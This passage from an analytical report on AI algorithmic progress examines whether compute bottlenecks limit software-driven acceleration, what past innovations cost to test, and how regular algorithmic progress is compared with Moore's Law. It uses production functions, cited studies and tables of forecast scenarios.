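| Good ideas | Continues at nearly the same rate, because more researchers have more ideas |
| Experiment compute | Slows, because more researchers have to share the same number of experiments |
| Training compute | Slows, because many new ideas save little compute until training runs get larger |

### Substitutes and complements

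Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Researchers and compute are substitutes if this works well, but complements if every good idea eventually needs a large test.

A simple production function puts a number on the difference. Let K be experiment compute, L the number of researchers and F the research effort they produce together:

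F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

The table starts from K = L = 1 and adds researchers without adding compute.

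| σ | F with 10 times the researchers | F with 100 times | F with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and F = 1/(½ + ½/L), which can never exceed 2. The ceiling is much higher when σ is 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value and calculates that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so ten years of progress would take four months. Showing that researchers and compute are complements therefore does not rule out very fast progress.

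### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages in this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. With w for wages and p for the price of a FLOP, the relationship is

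ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

The estimated σ was 2.58. At this value, halving the price of compute relative to wages makes companies use about six times (2^2.58) as much compute per employee, so they spend about three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. The price of such an experiment depends on the size of the run and the price of a FLOP. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP each year but the largest runs grow fourfold, a near-frontier experiment costs about three times as much each year. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

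The two results disagree because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This means they were substituting towards compute if it was getting cheaper, but couldn't easily do without it if it was getting more expensive.

The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also means the second version uses training compute to help explain a quantity calculated from training compute.

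The one-third ratio may be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The substitutes result is also less secure than it looks, because the estimate drops from 2.58 to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently.

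Whitfill and Wu conclude that σ is crucial to whether AI systems can accelerate progress by improving their own algorithms on a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate when r, the returns to research, is also above 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. This last condition may be too strict, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips train more test models of a given ability, so experiments could become more plentiful along with AI researchers. That helps only if such models are informative enough. If tests have to use as much compute as the largest training runs, better algorithms don't increase the number that fit on the chips.

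Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

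### What it cost to test past innovations

Published experiments show that many useful ideas needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama and DeepSeek, two openly released families of language models. For each, he estimated the compute used in the experiments described in the original paper.

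All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. A single Rubin GPU at its peak 16-bit speed could do that much computation in under three hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a full model. Some still need many chips at once. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, on hardware with about the speed of 50 H100s.

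Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and a limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The data don't fully support this conclusion. The count gives a minor change the same weight as the Transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. If nine out of ten ideas fail and each failure uses as much compute as a success, the compute needed per successful idea is ten times the published amount. Companies presumably wouldn't spend most of their research compute on experiments if testing ideas took as little compute as the published successes suggest. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it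 more carefully, so Barnett's limits might have blocked fewer innovations than he counts.

The compute used to develop a published innovation has grown by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed almost none. This is much faster than the price of compute has fallen, so researchers are spending more on experiments. But it is slower than the growth in the training compute of notable models, which is roughly 4.1-fold a year. Published experiments have therefore become smaller relative to the largest training runs, which is evidence against the assumption that useful experiments must be close to frontier size. Barnett expects that if the trend continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

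### Ideas that pay off only in large training runs

An idea that can be tested with little compute can still need a large training run to be worth much. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call scale-dependent advances "compute-dependent" and the rest "compute-independent". They used earlier papers to estimate the compute-equivalent gains of seven advances, then tested five of the seven on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

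| Advance | Type | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
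| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention reduces computation by linking each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text. Both made the smaller model less efficient and had roughly no net effect on the efficiency of the larger one, which is consistent with compute dependence but doesn't show a benefit. The combined gain from the advances classed as "independent" of compute fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. These results come from two small models trained for a twelfth of the steps that full training needs, so they can't show what happens in runs millions of times larger.

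The estimates from earlier papers are more informative, and they separate the compute needed to discover the Transformer from the scale at which it helps most. In the original translation experiments, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. Its advantage was already obvious at a scale many laboratories could afford, though it became far more valuable later.

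Researchers disagree about whether this is typical. Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, wrote in a guest article for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, and that companies with a lot of compute are more likely to find more of them. He reports that Tom Davidson, who co-authored several of the estimates of r, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. If he is right, companies need a lot of compute for experiments, but each experiment needs far less than a frontier run.

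Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute is the limit. Capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further adds nothing until T grows too, so researchers could invent better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

The real world is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would look for methods that work better at a fixed size. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. But Davidson gives a reason to expect slower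 progress on fixed hardware. Each increase in hardware let researchers try algorithms they couldn't have tried before, so they may have been collecting the easiest gains at every new scale.

### Progress on restricted chips: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to a real example of research with limited hardware, because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare the company's DeepSeek-V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better with one-eleventh of the training time in GPU hours (2.8 million, compared with 30.8 million for Llama). DeepSeek also used H800 chips, which are inferior to the H100s Meta used.

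DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The 11-fold figure measures chip time, so it includes savings from lower precision as well as from fewer operations. It also counts only the final model's training. If DeepSeek spent most of its compute on experiments, as OpenAI apparently did, the figure is little guide to how much compute it took to find and test the improvements.

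DeepSeek could also use ideas from better-equipped researchers elsewhere. It had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. The case shows that one company can make rapid progress with restricted chips while research continues around the world. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's chip supply stopped growing. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

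### Moore's Law as a cause of algorithmic progress

If experiments matter, cheaper chips have also helped researchers find better algorithms, and the two trends are not independent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, argue that Moore's Law has been the main driver of AI progress for decades. They use a production function with σ = 1:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

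Y is research output, K is the computing power available in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and A is a constant. The exponents come from national accounts. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by American research organisations, so the exponent is 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for computing.

The numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Ten years of Moore's Law multiply computing power by 32, and this growth alone would double output in the model (32^0.2 = 2). Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling compute raises it by only 15%. Moore's Law contributed so much, despite the small effect of each doubling, because computing power grew so quickly. Douglas and Verstyuk consider researchers the most underrated input, especially if Moore's Law slows down.

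The model fits papers and patents well over five decades, but these are poor measures of algorithmic progress. AI benchmark scores, a closer measure, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years on the paper's index, much faster than the model predicts. The paper's suggested explanation is that AI's share of all computing has risen, but its data can't show this. An exponent estimated for research organisations in general may also be far too low for AI companies, which spend much more of their money on computing.

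The exponent strongly affects how much research effort would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year and staff 2.5-fold, Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents imply that research effort grows 2.6-fold a year, and would still grow 2.1-fold if only staff increased. With two thirds of the weight on computing, as in the earlier estimate of r, growth in effort would drop from 3.0-fold to 1.4-fold a year. In both cases a slowdown in chips would eventually slow algorithmic progress too, so a forecast shouldn't assume that algorithms would keep improving as fast without the hardware gains.

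### The case that ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview that AI was returning to an "age of research". He described 2012 to 2020 as an earlier age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could rely on bigger models and datasets. He thinks further progress needs new ideas again, although researchers now have much bigger computers for testing them. He has a stake in this view because his company has far less computing power than the largest developers.

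The history of the Transformer supports him. Testing it took little enough compute that many universities and companies could have done so, which means a lack of compute can't explain why nobody had found it earlier. Researchers have had far more compute since 2017, yet advances as large as the Transformer have remained rare. Josephson's group found that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they could identify were the Transformer itself or derived from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and only occasionally 10-fold. At least 13 improvements of 1.2-fold are needed to equal one of 10-fold.

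After someone finds a good idea, people can easily underestimate what it took to find it. In 2017 the Transformer was one of many proposed designs, and researchers had to test a lot of them to learn which were worth developing. Experiments also give researchers new ideas, such as by showing where a model fails. The evidence suggests that a few exceptional ideas were not held back by a lack of experiments or chips, but that steady, smaller improvements probably depend much more on computing power for experiments.

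### What automated research changes

AI systems can already do much of the work of running an experiment, but they seem much weaker at deciding what to try and what the results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested this on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents received each paper's main research question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

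Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The original authors also knew the subject far better than ordinary reviewers would. But two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have been too harsh on work that took a different approach from their own.

Agents do better when a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle to find harder ones.

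AI models' research judgement also appears to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress can increase research effort. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. More AI researchers are of limited use while that share is large. If people still have to do a quarter of the work, research can go at most four times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

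The model in that paper leaves out compute for experiments, which could be a further limit. AIs that do research may design better experiments and so need fewer of them, but they also use chips that could run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought the agents were more useful than other uses of those chips.

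### How close AI is to accelerating its own progress

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a rough test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on it.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is 1. At that value, research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. In past data, multiplying effective compute by a factor F raised the index by about 6.5 × ln F points, so a doubling adds 4.5 points. AI progress can therefore sustain its own pace only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires

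ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154

or about 15% more research effort per point. Anything above this would make progress accelerate.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. That is well below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating on its own.

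Several of these numbers could be substantially wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Research effort also depends on computing as well as staff productivity. If staff have one-third of the weight and computing two-thirds, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The next table compares these cases with the increase needed.

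| Assumption | Change in research effort over 16 points | Per point |
|---|---|---|
| All research effort becomes 4 times as productive | 4-fold | 9% |
| All research effort becomes twice as productive | 2-fold | 4% |
| Staff become 4 times as productive, with a third of the weight | 1.6-fold | 3% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration if r = 1 | 12-fold | 15% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration if r = 2.1 | 3.2-fold | 7% |

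The last row uses the value of r implied by Anson Ho's guess that algorithms improve 10-fold a year. At that value, a true 9% gain per point would be enough to reach the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached it is therefore most convincing if self-reported gains are exaggerated or computing remains a large part of research effort, both of which seem likely.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI systems changed from occasional helpers into agents that can work for hours. The latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

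Even then, the faster progress might not last. AI systems will probably speed up some parts of training much more than others, especially parts where a computer can quickly check whether a change helps. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, training would still need half as much as before, a one-off twofold gain. Further progress would then depend on the process that AI had not yet learned to improve.

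## Whether algorithmic progress is regular enough to extrapolate

The simplest way to forecast algorithmic progress is to assume that the past rate will continue. This method worked for decades for chips. Whether it should work for algorithms depends on what made Moore's Law so regular, and on whether anything similar keeps algorithmic progress steady.

### Why Moore's Law kept to a schedule

The chip industry agreed on what to measure. Anyone could count the transistors on a chip or measure the width of its finest lines, so engineers, suppliers and customers all knew what the next step was. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's work at the chip companies Fairchild and Intel, he designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors.

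Intel could not keep to the schedule of Moore's law by itself. A new manufacturing process needs lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals and inspection tools from other companies, and each of these takes years to develop. A supplier has no customers if it finishes three years early and delays everyone else if it finishes late. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps.

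The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the American semiconductor roadmap to 1992. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016. Hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the American roadmap, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The roadmap listed a smallest feature size of 0.5 micrometres for 1992, 0.35 for 1995, 0.25 for 1998 and 0.18 for 2001. Each step roughly halves a transistor's area, but the steps were three years apart, so smaller features alone would have doubled the number of transistors on a chip only every three years. To double it every two years, chipmakers also needed bigger chips or denser layouts.

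Sales of each generation of chips funded the development of the next, and a company that fell behind risked losing customers to a rival. Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition eventually established Moore's Law as a fact in the industry.

### A target or an experience curve

The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a "self-fulfilling prophecy". On this view, chipmakers kept doubling their transistor counts because they had all planned to. If so, a field without a shared target would be less likely to progress steadily.

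Another explanation is the experience curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, perhaps because manufacturers learn by making things. As a formula,

y = B × x^(−w)

where y is the cost of one unit, x is the number of units ever made, and B and w are constants. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents a related argument that falling costs are inherent in the technology. Soviet engineers with no contact with the West would also have cut costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

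Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's rule with a generalised Moore's Law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year however much the industry produces. They used cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each year, they fitted the rules only to data from earlier years, forecast the later costs and compared these forecasts with the actual costs, which produced 37,745 forecast errors.

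Wright's rule did best, but Moore's was close behind because production of most of these goods also grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t gives Wright's rule with w = m/g. Suppose cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years. Cost then falls 29% with each doubling of production, and the data can't show whether time or production caused the fall.

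Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same for 51 products. They show that Wright's rule could clearly outperform Moore's only if the growth of production varied a lot from year to year, which it rarely did. They also point out that causation may run the other way, because a lower price can increase sales and therefore production. They cite other researchers who found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

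The history of chips does not settle whether steady progress requires a shared target either. Transistor counts grew exponentially for decades before the first roadmap, but Moore's Law was already an informal target. Data from other industries are stronger evidence that a target is unnecessary. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement even in beer, where a self-fulfilling prophecy seems unlikely. A steady percentage fall in cost seems to be common in manufacturing. The shared target more plausibly explains how so many chip companies advanced together, and perhaps how they sustained such a fast pace.

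### How large the forecast errors were

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They found that the square root of this error grew in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

√error = a + b × years

The rules had similar values, with a between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With values near the middle of these ranges, a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 at four years ahead, 1.5 at ten years and 3 at twenty.

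These are small errors, but most of the technologies improved slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that costs fluctuate more in technologies that improve faster. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that one year's surprise permanently shifts the path. The variance of the forecast error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical yearly deviation from the trend, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the past data. The first term comes from future surprises, and the second comes from not knowing the true trend.

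For the price of a transistor, they estimated a trend of −0.50 a year in natural logarithms, which is a fall of 39% a year, and a K of 0.24. With 37 yearly changes to learn from, the formula gives a standard error of

0.24 × √(4 + 16/37) = 0.51

for a forecast four years ahead. The central forecast is a 7.4-fold fall in price, and the actual fall should lie between about 4.5-fold and 12-fold two times out of three.

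These figures also allow a rough test of whether coordination made chip prices steadier. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to all their technologies predicts a K of 0.40 for a product improving as fast as the transistor, so transistor prices were unusually steady. But the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had a K of 0.38, slightly above the 0.36 that the line predicts. The same industry made both, so the figures are only weak evidence that its planning reduced the fluctuations.

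No similar price series exists for AI algorithms. If they improve 3-fold a year and are as erratic as the line suggests, their volatility, K, is about 0.86. With eleven years of past data, the forecast is then an 81-fold gain over four years, with a two-in-three chance of a gain between 11-fold and 600-fold. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, which narrows that range to about 23-fold to 290-fold. Both calculations extrapolate slightly beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. Neither calculation accounts for researchers' uncertainty about past algorithmic gains.

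### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Nobody can count algorithmic progress as one counts transistors. Most studies attribute to algorithms and data whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain.

Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way. The standard method, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957, starts from a production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is a country's output, K its capital (now meaning buildings and machines), L its labour and A its productivity. Nobody can observe A, so economists calculate its growth from the other quantities:

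growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and α is one third, productivity grows by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1%. But if capital really grew by 5.5%, productivity growth was only 0.5%, so correcting a 1.5-point error in capital growth halves the result.

The residual also includes every input that the calculation leaves out. Economists later explained part of Solow's residual by counting better-educated workers and better machines. Similarly, AI researchers tested old and new datasets and found that better data explained much of what people had called algorithmic progress. A residual can also change without warning. US productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, and economists still disagree about why.

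AI companies have customers who pay for improvements, as chipmakers did, but they have no shared roadmap that sets out which algorithm the field needs by which year. They also keep many of their methods and training budgets secret, so outsiders may mistake extra compute for a better algorithm. The rate of progress also depends on the task. The gains Hernandez and Brown measured work out to 1.7-fold a year in image recognition and 3.9-fold in translation.

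#### Time or compute

The algorithmic trend has the same ambiguity as Moore's and Wright's laws. If much of the gain depends on compute rather than time, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the trend was regular because training budgets grew steadily, not because new ideas arrived steadily.

As with Wright's rule, telling the two explanations apart requires looking at periods when the input stops growing smoothly. Epoch AI noted that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little, which hints that scale is not the whole explanation. This evidence can't settle the question, because it covers a single year and much of the compute data is missing.

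### Four years under different assumptions

A forecast depends heavily on which analogy it uses. The table shows how much compute it would take in four years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Assumed rate of progress | Gain over four years | Compute needed after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law | 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold a year | 81 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
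| 10-fold a year | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²² |

Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year is wider still, and compounds to between 16-fold and about 6 million-fold over four years. The top of this range is not believable as a forecast. Even in the last row of the table, a developer would match one of today's largest models with a sixtieth of the compute that Chinchilla used. A very high rate may describe a few years of rapid gains, but it quickly gives absurd results when compounded.

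If most of the measured gains depend on scale and training compute stops growing, extrapolating past gains would overstate future progress. A forecaster who had seen a 3-fold yearly gain would predict an 81-fold gain over four years, but the part that came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs would stop. Only new inventions and better data would add further gains, and past results suggest three possible rates for these.

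| What continues after compute stops growing | Factor per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller innovations counted by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| Better data and model recipes, at their 2019–2025 pace | 1.57 | 6 |
| The full gain at fixed compute estimated by Forethought | 1.9 | 13 |

The first row is probably too low, because it leaves out better data. The third is optimistic, because almost all of that past gain came from the switch to Transformers, and repeating it would take another invention of similar importance. The middle row is the most reasonable for pre-training, but it comes from small experiments and leaves out post-training, which may account for much recent progress. A forecast of about 6-fold is therefore uncertain, but continuing the 3-fold rate would overstate progress by a factor of about 13 in this case.

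The difference matters for rules that limit training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and that assumes algorithms improve 3-fold a year. At that rate, after four years a developer who obeyed the cap could match a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If algorithms improved only 6-fold over the four years, the developer could match only a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, and the cap would stay effective for much longer.

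Forethought adds that scale dependence could also make future progress faster than expected from past trends. Larger training runs may reveal useful algorithms that nobody could have noticed before. If compute grew to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, researchers might still have many such algorithms left to find, and past gains in smaller runs would provide little evidence of how many.

### Cotra's forecast

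Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, written at Open Philanthropy, is an early forecast whose assumption about algorithmic progress people can now check. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI system that could transform the world economy. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, which is close to Moore's Law. Her median estimate for when developers could afford to train such a system was around 2050.

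Cotra deliberately chose a rate much slower than the 16-month doubling in OpenAI's image recognition study. According to Epoch AI, one of her reasons was that researchers improve fastest at what benchmarks measure, so benchmark results overstate progress on harder and more general tasks. Later estimates suggest that her rate was too slow.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Fall in compute needed over six years |
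|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.26 to 1.41 | 4 to 8 |
| Better data and model recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 15 |
| Cost of matching GPT-2, without hardware gains | 1.9 | 47 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 390 |

All the later estimates are higher than Cotra's, but they differ on how much higher. Cotra asked how much less compute a system would need than with 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers the years in which the Transformer replaced older designs, so part of its 390-fold gain is not relevant to her question. The second and third rows start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Judging by those rows, her estimate was too low by a factor of between 2 and 12 over six years, or more if post-training has added a lot.

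An error in the yearly rate can move the forecast date by many years. Suppose the target needs a million times more effective compute than developers now have, and their training compute grows 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, reaching the target takes

ln(10⁶) / (ln 1.5 + ln 1.32) = 20 years

If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, it takes 10 years. These numbers are only an illustration, but the effect is similar in size to the one the blogger Scott Alexander described. According to Epoch AI, he argued that Cotra's median may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

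In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, for several reasons. Epoch AI thinks her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. It is too early to know whether her original date was wrong.

### How a current model projects progress

Many forecasters still treat algorithmic progress as a constant yearly factor. Gundlach and colleagues say that this is true of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about superhuman AI, and of GATE, an economic model of AI automation. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, do the same, although several of them also worked on the study of scale-dependent gains. They ask whether developers with a fixed budget will eventually catch up with the companies that spend the most. After t years, the two have

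fixed budget: (g_a × g_h)^t × C₀

growing budget: (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t × C₀

of effective compute. C₀ is the starting amount, g_a the yearly gain from algorithms and data, g_h the yearly gain in computation per dollar, and g_i the growth of the larger company's training compute. Both developers get the same g_a every year.

Part of the model's conclusion does not depend on this assumption. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, both developers approach the maximum and the gap between them disappears. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for any two constant growth rates, and for compute that grows more slowly than an exponential. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, the larger developer may stay ahead forever.

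The time it takes to catch up depends on g_a. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 90 times as much effective compute. If computation per dollar grows by 32% a year, a developer with a fixed budget needs 3.3 years to reach that level when algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but 7.2 years when it doubles every two years. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, smaller developers have a lower g_a than the largest companies, so they take longer to catch up than the model predicts.
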